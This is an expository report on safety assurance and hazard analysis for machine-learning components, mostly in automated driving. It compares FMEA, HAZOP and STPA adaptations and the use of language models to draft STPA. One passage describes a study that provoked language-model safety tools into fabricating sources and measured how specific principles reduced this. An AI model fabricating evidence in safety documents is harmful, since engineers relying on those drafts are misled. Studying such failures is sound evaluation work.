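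Salay and colleagues proposed rewriting the requirements in terms of their purpose. For example, the rule about variable names exists to help people understand a program and find its bugs, so the standard could instead require accepted techniques for increasing clarity. This would remove the bias towards conventional code. But ML developers would first need such techniques, and Salay and Czarnecki found no generally accepted set.

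### Two experts on the seven techniques

Henriksson and colleagues asked two experts in automotive functional safety how to adapt the seven techniques. Each expert answered in writing and then gave an interview, one of 48 minutes and the other of 30. The researchers reported three recommendations that the experts had in common:

- Apply requirements to the training process and the design of the network, instead of trying to understand the finished connections.
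- Measure how strongly the model's output reacts to small disturbances in its input.
- Design test cases more carefully, and include ways to detect that a model is uncertain or outside its training domain.

These are useful ideas, but two interviews can't show what safety engineers in general think. The researchers picked the experts at their own project's workshop and sent them Salay and colleagues' comments in advance, so the answers were not independent of the earlier analysis. Two people who agree that tests need better design might still disagree about whether a particular test is good enough. The results on coverage are also hard to interpret, because the paper lists branch coverage as "covered with current tooling" but also says that it is irrelevant whether a neural network has full branch coverage. Both can be true if a tool can measure branch coverage but the result means little.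 Henriksson and colleagues presented the study as a first step and planned to interview more people.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the University of York process that SMIRK's developers followed, adds safety work to each step of model development instead of repairing the old techniques one by one. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages with a hypothetical detector of stop signs:

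1. **Scoping.** Engineers give the component safety requirements that do not mention ML. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into ML terms. It requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines recall, precision and the position of the boxes. The score must hold across listed amounts of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
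3. **Data.** The team sets requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Its pictures come from Germany, so it removes signs that do not exist on British roads. Too few pictures show heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.
4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidate models and record the reasons for their decisions. Among the models that pass the internal test, they choose the one with the best balance of missed and imaginary signs.
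5. **Verification.** Other people test the model on data that the developers have not used. In the example, they increase the fog until the score falls below 0.90.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the model on the car's own hardware. The car's computer stores the parameters less precisely than the development computer does, which can make the model worse, so the team repeats the verification tests there.

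At each stage, the team fills in a template argument with its evidence, and together these arguments form the safety case for the component.

In ordinary ML testing, developers usually want test data that resemble the training data. The AMLAS verification team instead deliberately includes a larger share of difficult cases than the model would meet on the road, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. This helps the team find the model's weaknesses, but it also means they can't use the test results directly as an estimate of the model's error rate on the road.

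The weak point of AMLAS is the step from scoping to requirements. Two detectors can both score 0.90 even though one misses more signs and the other reports more signs that aren't there. Paterson and colleagues say that the team must show that the score guarantees the original three requirements, but they do not do the calculation. They also list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. AMLAS is therefore a good guide to what a team has to argue, but it gives much less help in deciding how much evidence is enough. Teams have applied it to a sepsis treatment adviser, a wildfire alert system and SMIRK, but these cases do not yet show that it prevents accidents.

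AMLAS also assumes a fixed, labelled data set. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, so it generates its data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces AMLAS's three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan written by an independent team. If the model trains in a simulator, the requirements for accurate and complete data become requirements for the simulator.

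### Standards and guidance since 2024

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety in all industries. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the necessary assurance. Class III has no known methods of this kind.

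Aviation has moved more slowly towards a binding standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a report on design assurance for neural networks, which Mohseni and colleagues cite as an attempt to extend safety engineering to learning algorithms. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and adds "learning assurance", a set of steps for data and training, to the usual development process. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies whose standards aviation regulators often accept, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for developing learned components, which was still a draft in 2025.

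Carmakers have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle as an iterative version of the V-model. Engineers outline the safety argument and derive requirements for the AI system, then requirements for the data. They build and test the system, check it again inside the vehicle, and monitor it in use. Anyone who modifies the AI system must have it approved again before release.

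Unlike in the classical V-model, changes to requirements can also move up from the model to the vehicle. If the team can't find suitable data or the model can't meet its target, engineers may revise the requirements for the AI system and the safety concept of the whole vehicle. For example, they could restrict where the car may drive itself or add a second sensor.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm use the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the learned component mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, drivers may let go of the wheel in the wrong place. Under ISO 26262 the hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which gives a classification of QM (quality management) and so requires no special rigour. ISO 21448 still requires a closer look, because neither severity nor controllability is zero. The team therefore wrote safety requirements for a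 component that a functional safety analysis alone would have missed.

One of these requirements confuses units in the same way as the National Academies' comparison. It requires the component to classify the car's location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requirement has the component assess the location five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each assessment counts as a classification, the 99% limit allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows one. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list only as a proof of concept, but linking every requirement to a hazard in the lifecycle evidently doesn't stop people from writing inconsistent requirements.

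Werling and colleagues see a larger gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already used the older standards to convert the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. Those standards give no method for doing this for a car whose driver may look away.

### Estimating a battery's charge

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a simpler component, which estimates the state of charge (the percentage of capacity remaining) of an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

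In their design, a neural network estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. A conventional monitor also reads the voltage and temperature, and blocks the network's output when it could lead to dangerous overheating. Engineers develop the network under ISO/PAS 8800. They apply ISO 26262 to the monitor, the conventional code that prepares the network's inputs, and the complete function. The network is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can catch every dangerous failure. Skoglund and colleagues checked the list of sensor faults in ISO 26262 and found some that the network would still have to handle, such as a reading stuck at a plausible value.

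They then tested how faulty inputs affect the network's estimates. The computer stores each input as 64 bits, and they fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They did this with both values for 62 bits of each of the three inputs, which makes 372 faults, and compared the estimates with those from clean data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors and faults in the temperature the smallest. But fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data the most, so an engineer who looked only at the corrupted inputs would have expected temperature faults to matter most.

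The experiment supports the case for a monitor, but Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for later. If the monitor and the network read voltage from the same sensor, a fault in that sensor could give both a wrong reading. The data also covered only discharging, although the worst hazard arises during charging. A stuck bit is a conventional fault that engineers have long known how to inject. The test does not show how well the network would perform with correct readings from an old or very cold battery, conditions in which a lack of suitable training data would matter.

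### What survives retraining

When a team retrains a model, some of the old evidence still holds and some does not.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety goals | still valid if the function and its operating conditions have not changed |
| Requirements for the component | still valid unless experience has shown a mistake in them |
| Checks on the data | valid for the old data, so the team must check what it added |
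| Test results and proofs about the model | the team must repeat them |
| Tests on the car's hardware | the team must repeat them |
| Evidence for a safeguard that does not use the model | still valid |
| Hours driven without a failure | they belong to the old model |

Test results for one model do not carry over to another because, as Salay and colleagues explain, two models that behave alike on average may work differently internally. A programmer can often show that changing one function leaves another unaffected, but an ML developer has no comparable argument about changes to a model's parameters.

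Driving hours are the most expensive test evidence to replace when a model changes. Showing that a model matches human drivers' rate of severe injuries takes 20 million hours of driving. A company that released a new model every month and had to repeat those hours each time would need about 27,000 cars driving day and night. It would need only five cars if the target were one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours.

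Repeating the tests also makes the test data less useful. If a model fails verification and the developers retrain it to fix the failures, the verification data have influenced development. After several rounds, a good result may show only that the team has learned to pass this particular test. The verification team therefore needs a supply of new data as well as a copy of the old data.

Freezing the model would avoid these costs, but a model that was acceptable at release can become unsafe as its surroundings change. The National Academies call a road an open world, meaning that a car will encounter new things there even inside its ODD. When a new kind of vehicle appears, someone has to collect pictures of it, retrain the detector and perhaps change how the car plans its path. The committee considers this repeated updating a requirement for any system in an open world.

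The hazard analysis can go out of date too. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, people noticed that it could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard during design, and the discovery led to a review of the original analysis.

Present procedures make quick updates difficult. For *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight people from the car industry about automated driving. Engineers must analyse the impact of every change before making it, which takes so much work that companies tend to save up changes and analyse them together. This delays both the improvements and the data from driving with them. A new hazard analysis takes weeks to months, and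 even a slight change to the permitted speed range can require one. The researchers, two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, chose interviewees from their own network, so the durations may not be typical. Retraining a model for the same task and conditions should not normally require a new hazard analysis, but someone still has to establish that neither has changed.

### Adapt, replace or restrict

Salay and colleagues, AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 all adapt the existing lifecycle. The best argument for this is that most of a car's safety work does not concern the model. Brakes, wiring, monitors and integration tests still need ISO 26262, and within a single lifecycle an engineer can trace a requirement for pictures of fog back to the hazard behind it. But an adapted technique can keep its name without remaining effective. Code review can find a mistake in a program before it runs, but inspecting a training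 script does not find mistakes in the trained model.

The alternative is a new engineering discipline that starts from uncertainty. Engineers would measure the errors of each component and calculate their effect on the whole vehicle, rather than try to resolve every error as ISO 26262 expects. They would also design systems to respond to uncertainty. In an example from the National Academies, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and moves closer for a better look. Werling and colleagues partly adopt this approach by using largely the same statistical methods for learned and conventional components, but they keep the V-model. The drawback of a new discipline is that it would have no track record, whereas existing methods have been used for decades.

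The Dagstuhl seminar advised restricting learned components, for now, to functions whose failure people can accept, so that nobody has to rely on evidence that doesn't exist yet. Salay and Czarnecki propose a milder rule that allows ML only where programming can't do the job. For example, engineers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with lidar or radar, but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Sometimes the broader requirement is enough, since a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians.

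Restriction can cause harm, because a car without pedestrian detection will hit some people whom an imperfect detector would have saved. Restriction also depends on knowing which functions are harmless, and the hands-off feature was rated QM.

The right choice depends on the component. If a simple safeguard can stop every dangerous output, as a limit on steering force does for lane keeping with an attentive driver, an adapted lifecycle is probably enough. Pedestrian detection in a car without an attentive driver has no such safeguard. Engineers using the adapted standards must still work out the acceptable error rate for it themselves, and the case for new statistical methods is much stronger. Until those methods can support a convincing safety case, restricting the use of machine learning is the safer default.

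## Hazard analysis methods applied to learned components

A team has to identify the hazards first, whether it adapts the existing lifecycle, replaces it or restricts the use of ML. Researchers have tried FMEA, HAZOP and STPA on learned components. Most of their changes to these methods extend the analysis beyond the finished product to how developers built the model.

### FMEA: from broken parts to pipeline steps

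Khlaaf rejects FMEA for learned components mainly because engineers developed it for hardware that fails at random. In her view, measuring how often a model "breaks" would not identify the design problem behind its mistakes. She also objects that FMEA deals with defects in single components, so it leaves out harm that arises from how components interact. She would start from a method for whole systems, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

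The point about random failures applies mainly to FMEA with measured failure rates, but engineers often use FMEA without measured rates. Carter, Chan and colleagues, in the *Journal of System Safety* issue *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), quote an aerospace guideline that allows a qualitative FMEA for software. Manufacturers use process FMEA, in which the analyst examines the steps of making a product instead of its parts.

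Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *The ML FMEA*, applied process FMEA to model development. They work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the released model, and supply a template that already lists failure modes, causes and good practices for each step. One row looks like this:

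| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases |
| Good practice | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
| Effect on the vehicle, ratings, actions, owner | The team fills these in |

The team rates each failure's severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, where a high detection rating means that the failure is hard to detect. It multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and works on the highest numbers first. This can put a minor failure rated 3 × 5 × 5, which scores 75, ahead of a possibly fatal one rated 10 × 2 × 3, which scores 60.

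The method answers Khlaaf's point about random failures well because it doesn't require a failure rate for the model. The analyst looks instead for mistakes in how people built the model, which are systematic. The method doesn't answer her point about interactions between components, since a pipeline table doesn't include the driver, brakes or road. Schmitt and colleagues accept that their method is only one part of a safety case.

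The template is closer to a checklist of good ML practice than to a hazard analysis. Apart from the effect, the row above would be the same for a pedestrian detector and a film recommender. Some remedies also don't address their causes. For badly designed input features, the template recommends documenting every transformation of the data, which doesn't improve the features. Schmitt and colleagues give examples from self-driving but leave demonstrating the method's benefits to future work.

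In work funded by the US Army, Carter and colleagues propose an FMEA of the training data alone. The analyst takes each source and attribute of the planned data, asks how it could be wrong or missing, and traces the effect on the model. They base the FMEA table on CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,469 entries on what can go wrong in computer vision. The team does this before collecting data so that it can gather the safety-critical data first. It later checks the finished data set against the list, addresses gaps with synthetic data or a new requirement on another part of the system, and reports any that remain to the certification authority.

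This list is more promising than general good practices because each entry concerns something a camera might see. A team that worked through such a list before choosing the JAAD videos for its British crossing would probably have noticed much earlier that the videos lacked fog. But the article describes a procedure and includes no trained model, so it can't show whether data chosen this way lead to fewer dangerous errors.

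### HAZOP: three levels and new guide words

HAZOP began in the chemical industry, where "less" could mean too little water in a tank. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted it for learned components and called the result HILLS. Their reason for changing it was that HAZOP works well on fairly simple systems but becomes unmanageable on complex ones. They therefore divide the system into three levels and analyse each separately:

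- The **system level** covers users, hardware and the flow of data between components, much as in ordinary HAZOP.
- The **ML-lifecycle level** covers the work of developers, such as collecting and labelling data.
- The **inner-ML level** covers the layers of the network, or blocks of layers if the network is large.

At each level, the analyst lists the functions to examine, called nodes, and combines guide words with each node's attributes. Qi and colleagues redefined some of the existing guide words. "Less" now means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

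Their case was an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it, using a neural network to detect objects in camera images. They defined 11 nodes: three at the system level, six at the lifecycle level and two inside the model. Here is one result from each level:

| | System | ML lifecycle | Inner ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Data flow from camera to classifier | Labelling | Feature extraction |
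| Deviation | No action | Wrong label | Wrong extraction |
| Consequence | Erratic trajectory | Low prediction accuracy | Information lost from the image |
| Cause | Sensor briefly sends no data | People make labelling mistakes | Unsuitable setting in a layer that shrinks the image |
| Remedy | Acoustic guidance as a second source | Sanity check on the labels | Another way of shrinking it |

Qi and colleagues call the consequences at the two lower levels "latent hazards" because a wrong label can't sink a vehicle by itself. They assume that problems are easier to mitigate at the higher levels, and an analyst who has dealt with every hazard there can skip analysing the inside of the model.

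Analysing the lifecycle improves on analysing only the finished vehicle, which would stop at "misclassification" and not cover who labelled the pictures. Some remedies are still placeholders, such as keeping the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", where the difficulty is choosing X.

Connecting the levels is also unsolved. An engineer needs to know which labelling mistakes can make the vehicle hit the dock. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word at two levels, so that "no localisation" in the model might be linked to "no action" in the vehicle. They acknowledge that this works only if the analysts chose identical words, and that the choice is subjective. They also sketch a network of conditional probabilities, but the numbers are illustrative. They did not run ordinary HAZOP on the same vehicle, so nobody knows how many of the hazards it would have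 found.

### STPA: adding developers and network layers

Several of the same researchers then turned to STPA. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, began with a survey. Their search returned 144 papers, of which 31 actually applied STPA to systems that learn. They identified two gaps:

- **Most studies covered only the system in operation.** According to the survey's table, just 2 of the 31 also modelled development, although the cause of a model's mistake may lie in its data or training.
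- **Every study treated the model as a single box.** None looked at the layers inside it.

Their extension, DeepSTPA, keeps the steps of STPA but draws a larger control diagram that includes the developers and the layers of the model. They tried it on an emergency braking function that learns by trial and error when to brake. Developers of such a function write a reward function, which scores the outcome of each action during training. The paper discusses five unsafe control actions:

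| Source | Unsafe control action | Visible in ordinary STPA of the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer preparing the training | Writes an incomplete reward function | No |
| Developer training the model | Chooses wrong training settings | No |
| Braking component | Does not give the correct signal | Yes |
| Image-processing layer | Extracts too little information because its window or step is too large | No |
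| Output stage | Misjudges the value of the best action | No |

Qi and colleagues compared this analysis with other researchers' published analysis of emergency braking, which used ordinary STPA. They rated STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively". They rated DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty as high and STPA's as low. They concluded that DeepSTPA is more effective for systems with learned components.

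The comparison is weak evidence. Qi and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, and they call the result unsurprising because a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. They did not count the hazards in either analysis or look for hazards that both had missed, so "comprehensively" can only mean that DeepSTPA covered more than the older analysis.

Adding the developers is also more convincing than adding the layers. Developers decide what goes into a reward function, and a reviewer can ask whether it penalises braking too late. But the analysis of the output stage produces requirements such as balancing exploration of new actions against the use of known ones. This is standard advice for training any model of this kind, with no particular connection to cars, and a tester could not tell from its wording whether a developer had followed it.

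### Hazard contribution modes

None of these extended methods establishes when a wrong output from a model endangers someone. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) offers a way to classify the possibilities. A hazard contribution mode is a way in which a model's output can put the whole system into a hazardous state. It differs from a failure mode because some failures are harmless and some correct outputs are dangerous.

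Smith and colleagues distinguish three limits on an output's error that people often merge. These are the limits for counting as accurate, for meeting the requirement, and for keeping the system safe. In an example with invented numbers, suppose developers call a lane position accurate if it is within 20 centimetres of the true position, but a narrow lane at some roadworks leaves a margin of only 15. An output that is 18 centimetres off would count as accurate but still be hazardous.

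The other distinction is whether the output is expected, meaning that the model performs in use as it did in validation, on inputs that the requirements cover. Combining the two distinctions gives four modes:

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping model precisely locates old lane markings that no longer apply |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
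| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid an aircraft, as its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

An ML developer who looked only at errors would miss both accurate modes, and an FMEA could miss them too if the analyst asked only how the model might fail. Smith and colleagues recommend using the modes alongside FMEA. Teams can try to prevent the expected modes by adding the dangerous conditions to the data or the loss function. They depend more on safeguards that work during operation for the unexpected modes, such as a monitor or a second, differently designed component.

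The scheme is useful for sorting known cases but doesn't provide a way to find them, and Smith and colleagues say it isn't complete. Whether a case counts as expected also depends on what a team has thought of. For example, a team that has read the paper's example of the pedestrian in dark clothes could hardly call that miss unexpected.

### FMEA and STPA on the same product

The best side-by-side use of two hazard analysis methods is in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues at Google Research and McGill University. They applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from written descriptions, to see whether the methods would reveal social and ethical risks. To learn how people build and use such software, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate it.

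They ran both methods on three parts of the product's life. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

| What they analysed | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data for the training set | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters for text and images | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries. These totals are weak evidence of which method is better, because an analyst can split one problem into several entries, and Rismani and colleagues did not try to be exhaustive.

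Both methods revealed a problem that Rismani and colleagues had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The model then could not draw what those words describe, and artists from those groups would find it less useful. The problem is easy to overlook because the filter seems unrelated to safety.

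Only STPA found problems between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements delivers them to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. In another, the product team never sees the results from the filter that checks finished images, so it may set the wrong limits on the model. In the FMEA, the analyst went through the filtering steps one by one, and none of those steps involved communication between teams.

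Rismani and colleagues treated development teams as controllers without changing STPA. The gap the survey identified around development therefore comes from where analysts draw the system boundary, and closing it doesn't require a new method.

The study's authors had not invented FMEA or STPA, so they had less reason to favour either. But the same person led both analyses, so what she learned from one could have influenced the other. Four of the authors had some experience with both methods, but none had ten years or more in safety engineering. They judged novelty by comparing their findings with published work. Companies rarely publish their internal problems, so some findings that seemed new may have been familiar to the people who build these products.

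### A pedestrian detector at dusk

We can compare the two methods using an invented example of a physical hazard. A car's emergency braking relies on a camera and a trained pedestrian detector, and the driver is supposed to pay attention. Half an hour after sunset, someone in a dark coat steps off the kerb. The detector doesn't report the person, and the car doesn't brake.

An analyst using FMEA on the development pipeline goes through the steps and asks what could have gone wrong at each:

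| Step | What could go wrong | Why | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | Nobody asks for pictures taken at dusk | The form offers only "day" and "night" | Specify light levels |
| Collect data | Few dusk pictures arrive | Test drivers finish work at five | Schedule drives by sunset |
| Label data | Dark figures have no box | Annotators can't see them either | Label from a brighter or later image |
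| Tune the model | The model detects the person, but its confidence score is below the threshold | Most of the tuning pictures show daylight | Check the threshold at each light level |
| Analyse the model | Poor results at dusk go unnoticed | The team looks only at overall recall | Report recall at dusk separately |

Overall recall could hide the problem in the last row, as it hid SMIRK's misses at the edge of the frame. The labelling row comes from HILLS because the eleven steps of ML FMEA don't include a separate one for labelling.

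An analyst using STPA starts with the loss, an injured pedestrian, and the hazard, a car that keeps moving towards someone in its path. The main control action is the command to brake. The analyst checks four ways in which it can be unsafe:

- **Not given:** the computer doesn't brake although a person is in the way.
- **Given when it shouldn't be:** the computer brakes hard for a shadow while another car follows closely.
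- **Given too late:** the computer brakes only once the headlights reach the person.
- **Stopped too soon:** the computer releases the brake because the detector loses the person for a few frames.

The analyst then looks for reasons. The computer may treat "nothing detected" as "nothing there" because the detector cannot report that the picture is too dark. The specification may limit the function to daylight although no part of the car measures the light, so the function stays on after dark. The driver may trust the system at dusk because it worked all afternoon and the dashboard shows no change, which leaves the driver and the computer each relying on the other, as in Tempe.

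| Cause of the collision | Pipeline FMEA | STPA of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dusk pictures | Yes | Only if the diagram includes the developers |
| Missing labels on dark figures | Yes | Only if the diagram includes the developers |
| Threshold tuned on daylight | Yes | Perhaps, as a reason for braking late |
| No signal that it is too dark | No | Yes |
| Driver unaware that the function is unreliable | No | Yes |
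| Brake released when the detector loses the person | No | Yes |

The remedies differ too. FMEA leads mostly to better data and tests, which may improve the detector but can't guarantee that it will detect the next person in a dark coat. STPA leads to a light sensor and a warning to the driver, which would help even if the detector never improved. A team with time for only one analysis would do better to start with STPA of the car, because it shows how much depends on the detector. The team would still need something like the pipeline table to find out why the detector performs poorly at dusk.

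With either method, an analyst has to think of dusk unaided or find it on a list such as CV-HAZOP. The example shows only where each method directs attention, and a real team might find more or fewer causes with either.

### Language models as drafting assistants

Hazard analysis takes time and expertise that many software teams don't have, and developers often hesitate to add it to fast-moving projects. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose that a language model draft the steps of STPA while people check the important ones. This position paper from Carnegie Mellon University has one worked example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

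OpenAI's language model GPT-4o suggested people and organisations that the product might affect, including indirect ones such as local businesses, and the team arrived at a list of 20. The model then proposed what each could lose and which conditions could lead to each loss, resulting in 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model merged similar hazards under human supervision, leaving 50.

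The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard, and the researchers chose and combined the ones they considered worthwhile. They then checked some of the new safeguards for unsafe control actions and realized that their monitoring dashboard would be useless unless someone was assigned to check it.

One of the 50 hazards was that the chatbot could recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated it without a systematic analysis. But they designed safeguards for three other hazards that are unlikely to injure a hiker: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard and no way to withdraw consent. The example was meant to illustrate the process, but it also shows that a long list of hazards doesn't make the most dangerous one easy to identify. Merging 1,159 hazards into 50 carries a similar risk, because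 an unusual hazard can be overlooked once it is grouped under a more general one.

Hong and colleagues warn against relying too much on the language model, and expect that developers without safety training might carry out shallower analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) examines the separate question of how a draft affects the judgement of the engineer who reviews it.

Human checks seem necessary. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another system-based method on their own. Both models showed weaknesses, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions better.

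In a more recent test, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) at Iowa State University built a tool that does not rely on the language model to be thorough. The model lists the controllers and their control actions. Ordinary program code then creates four slots for every action, one for each way it can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The model can't skip a category, but if it omits a controller, such as the driver, the code creates no slots for that controller's actions.

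Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on three conventional systems: emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Counts were fairly stable when they repeated the runs with four of the models. But a model that lists more control actions has more slots to fill, so a high count may partly mean that the model divided the system more finely. They measured coverage by searching the text for key phrases and did not compare it with an expert's analysis. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

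They then had the tool analyse itself, since an AI tool that drafts safety documents can cause harm by inventing a standard or losing track of which model wrote what. They had already derived eight rules for governing such tools, such as a requirement to log every call to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced text matching all eight, while two older OpenAI models matched three.

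The measure behind this apparent progress is unreliable. In the same test, the older pair matched six rules without any written principles in its instructions, more than it did with the full set. An earlier run had suggested the opposite, but that result did not recur when the test was repeated. Tetteh and colleagues report this and conclude that the score can't measure how well the instructions work.

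Their clearest result is that specific instructions improved the answers far more than general ones. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as citing a made-up source, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without special instructions, 1.05 with general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 specific principles for safety analysis, which include writing measurable constraints and not fabricating evidence. The principles make the drafts more disciplined, but a well-written draft can still omit an important hazard.

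### Counting missed hazards

Except in the text-to-image study, the people who proposed each adaptation of FMEA, HAZOP or STPA also supplied its examples. They know the method best and can choose a system that suits it. A long list of hazards from such an example is weak evidence that the method works, because nobody knows how long the list should have been.

There is a standard way to estimate this, which biologists use to count animals. Two teams analyse the same system separately. If the first finds n₁ hazards, the second finds n₂, and m of them are the same, then the total number is roughly

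N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher.

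The result also depends on when two hazards count as the same. If a stricter judge accepts only 15 matches, the estimate rises to 80 hazards, of which 25 are missing. Tetteh and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared analyses by different models. Their first program matched items by label and reported total disagreement, because the models had named the same controllers differently. A later version compared the words in each item, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a program that compared meanings.

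Another option is to compare a new method's results with the work of experienced engineers. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) does this for hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements drafted by language models. Such a comparison can reveal what the engineers found and the method missed, but not what both missed.

Researchers could use past accidents to compare hazard analysis methods. They could give analysts the design documents of a system such as Uber's test vehicle as they stood before the crash, and see which method helps them find the discarded object history or the one-second braking delay. The analysts would have to be unfamiliar with the case. If language models did the analysis, researchers would need an accident whose report has never been published, since a model may well have been trained on the NTSB's findings.

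## What machine-learning practitioners say about hazard analysis

Researchers, not product teams, have done most published hazard analyses of learned components. Rismani and colleagues, for example, did the text-to-image analyses themselves. A method that works well for a researcher with ten hours to spare can still fail in a company whose ML developers don't know it, have no time for it or see no reason to use it.

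A few researchers have interviewed practitioners about hazard analysis. The interviews mostly concern unfair, offensive or unreliable software, so they are better evidence of how ML teams work than of how well FMEA or STPA would find physical hazards.

### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022 to learn how companies manage the social and ethical risks of ML, such as discrimination, and whether FMEA and STPA could help. All 30 worked on these risks, but none had expertise in safety engineering, and only two were engineers who designed and built ML systems. The others were researchers (11), analysts and advisers (9) and managers (8).

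Interview participants first described their current practice, which was far less orderly than a safety lifecycle. They had no agreed definition of a social or ethical risk. Some meant harm to users or society, while others meant a breach of the company's published principles or of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists think about harm, while engineers think about failure. Teams usually began by brainstorming possible harms and reading about similar products. Engineers routinely tested accuracy, recall and precision, but had to devise new tests for social harms for each project. After launch, companies relied on users, journalists and outside auditors to tell them about harms they had missed.

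In the second part, the interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The participant then had about ten minutes per method to consider how it might work on an ML system they had assessed before. They liked the structure of both methods but expected difficulties at almost every step:

| Step | What participants found useful | What they expected to be difficult |
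|---|---|---|
| FMEA: list functions or steps | It suits a product's uses or the stages of model development | Functions inside a model have no clear boundaries |
| FMEA: list failure modes | They could readily name some | They doubted that they could find them all |
| FMEA: trace effects | It can draw attention to the people harmed | Whose interests count: the company's, the users' or society's? |
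| FMEA: find causes and controls | Companies can change a design once they know the cause | The causes of social harms are still a research problem |
| STPA: define losses | It starts with the people who could suffer harm | Teams need guidance on values |
| STPA: draw the control structure | It limits an otherwise endless search for problems | Where does the system end? |
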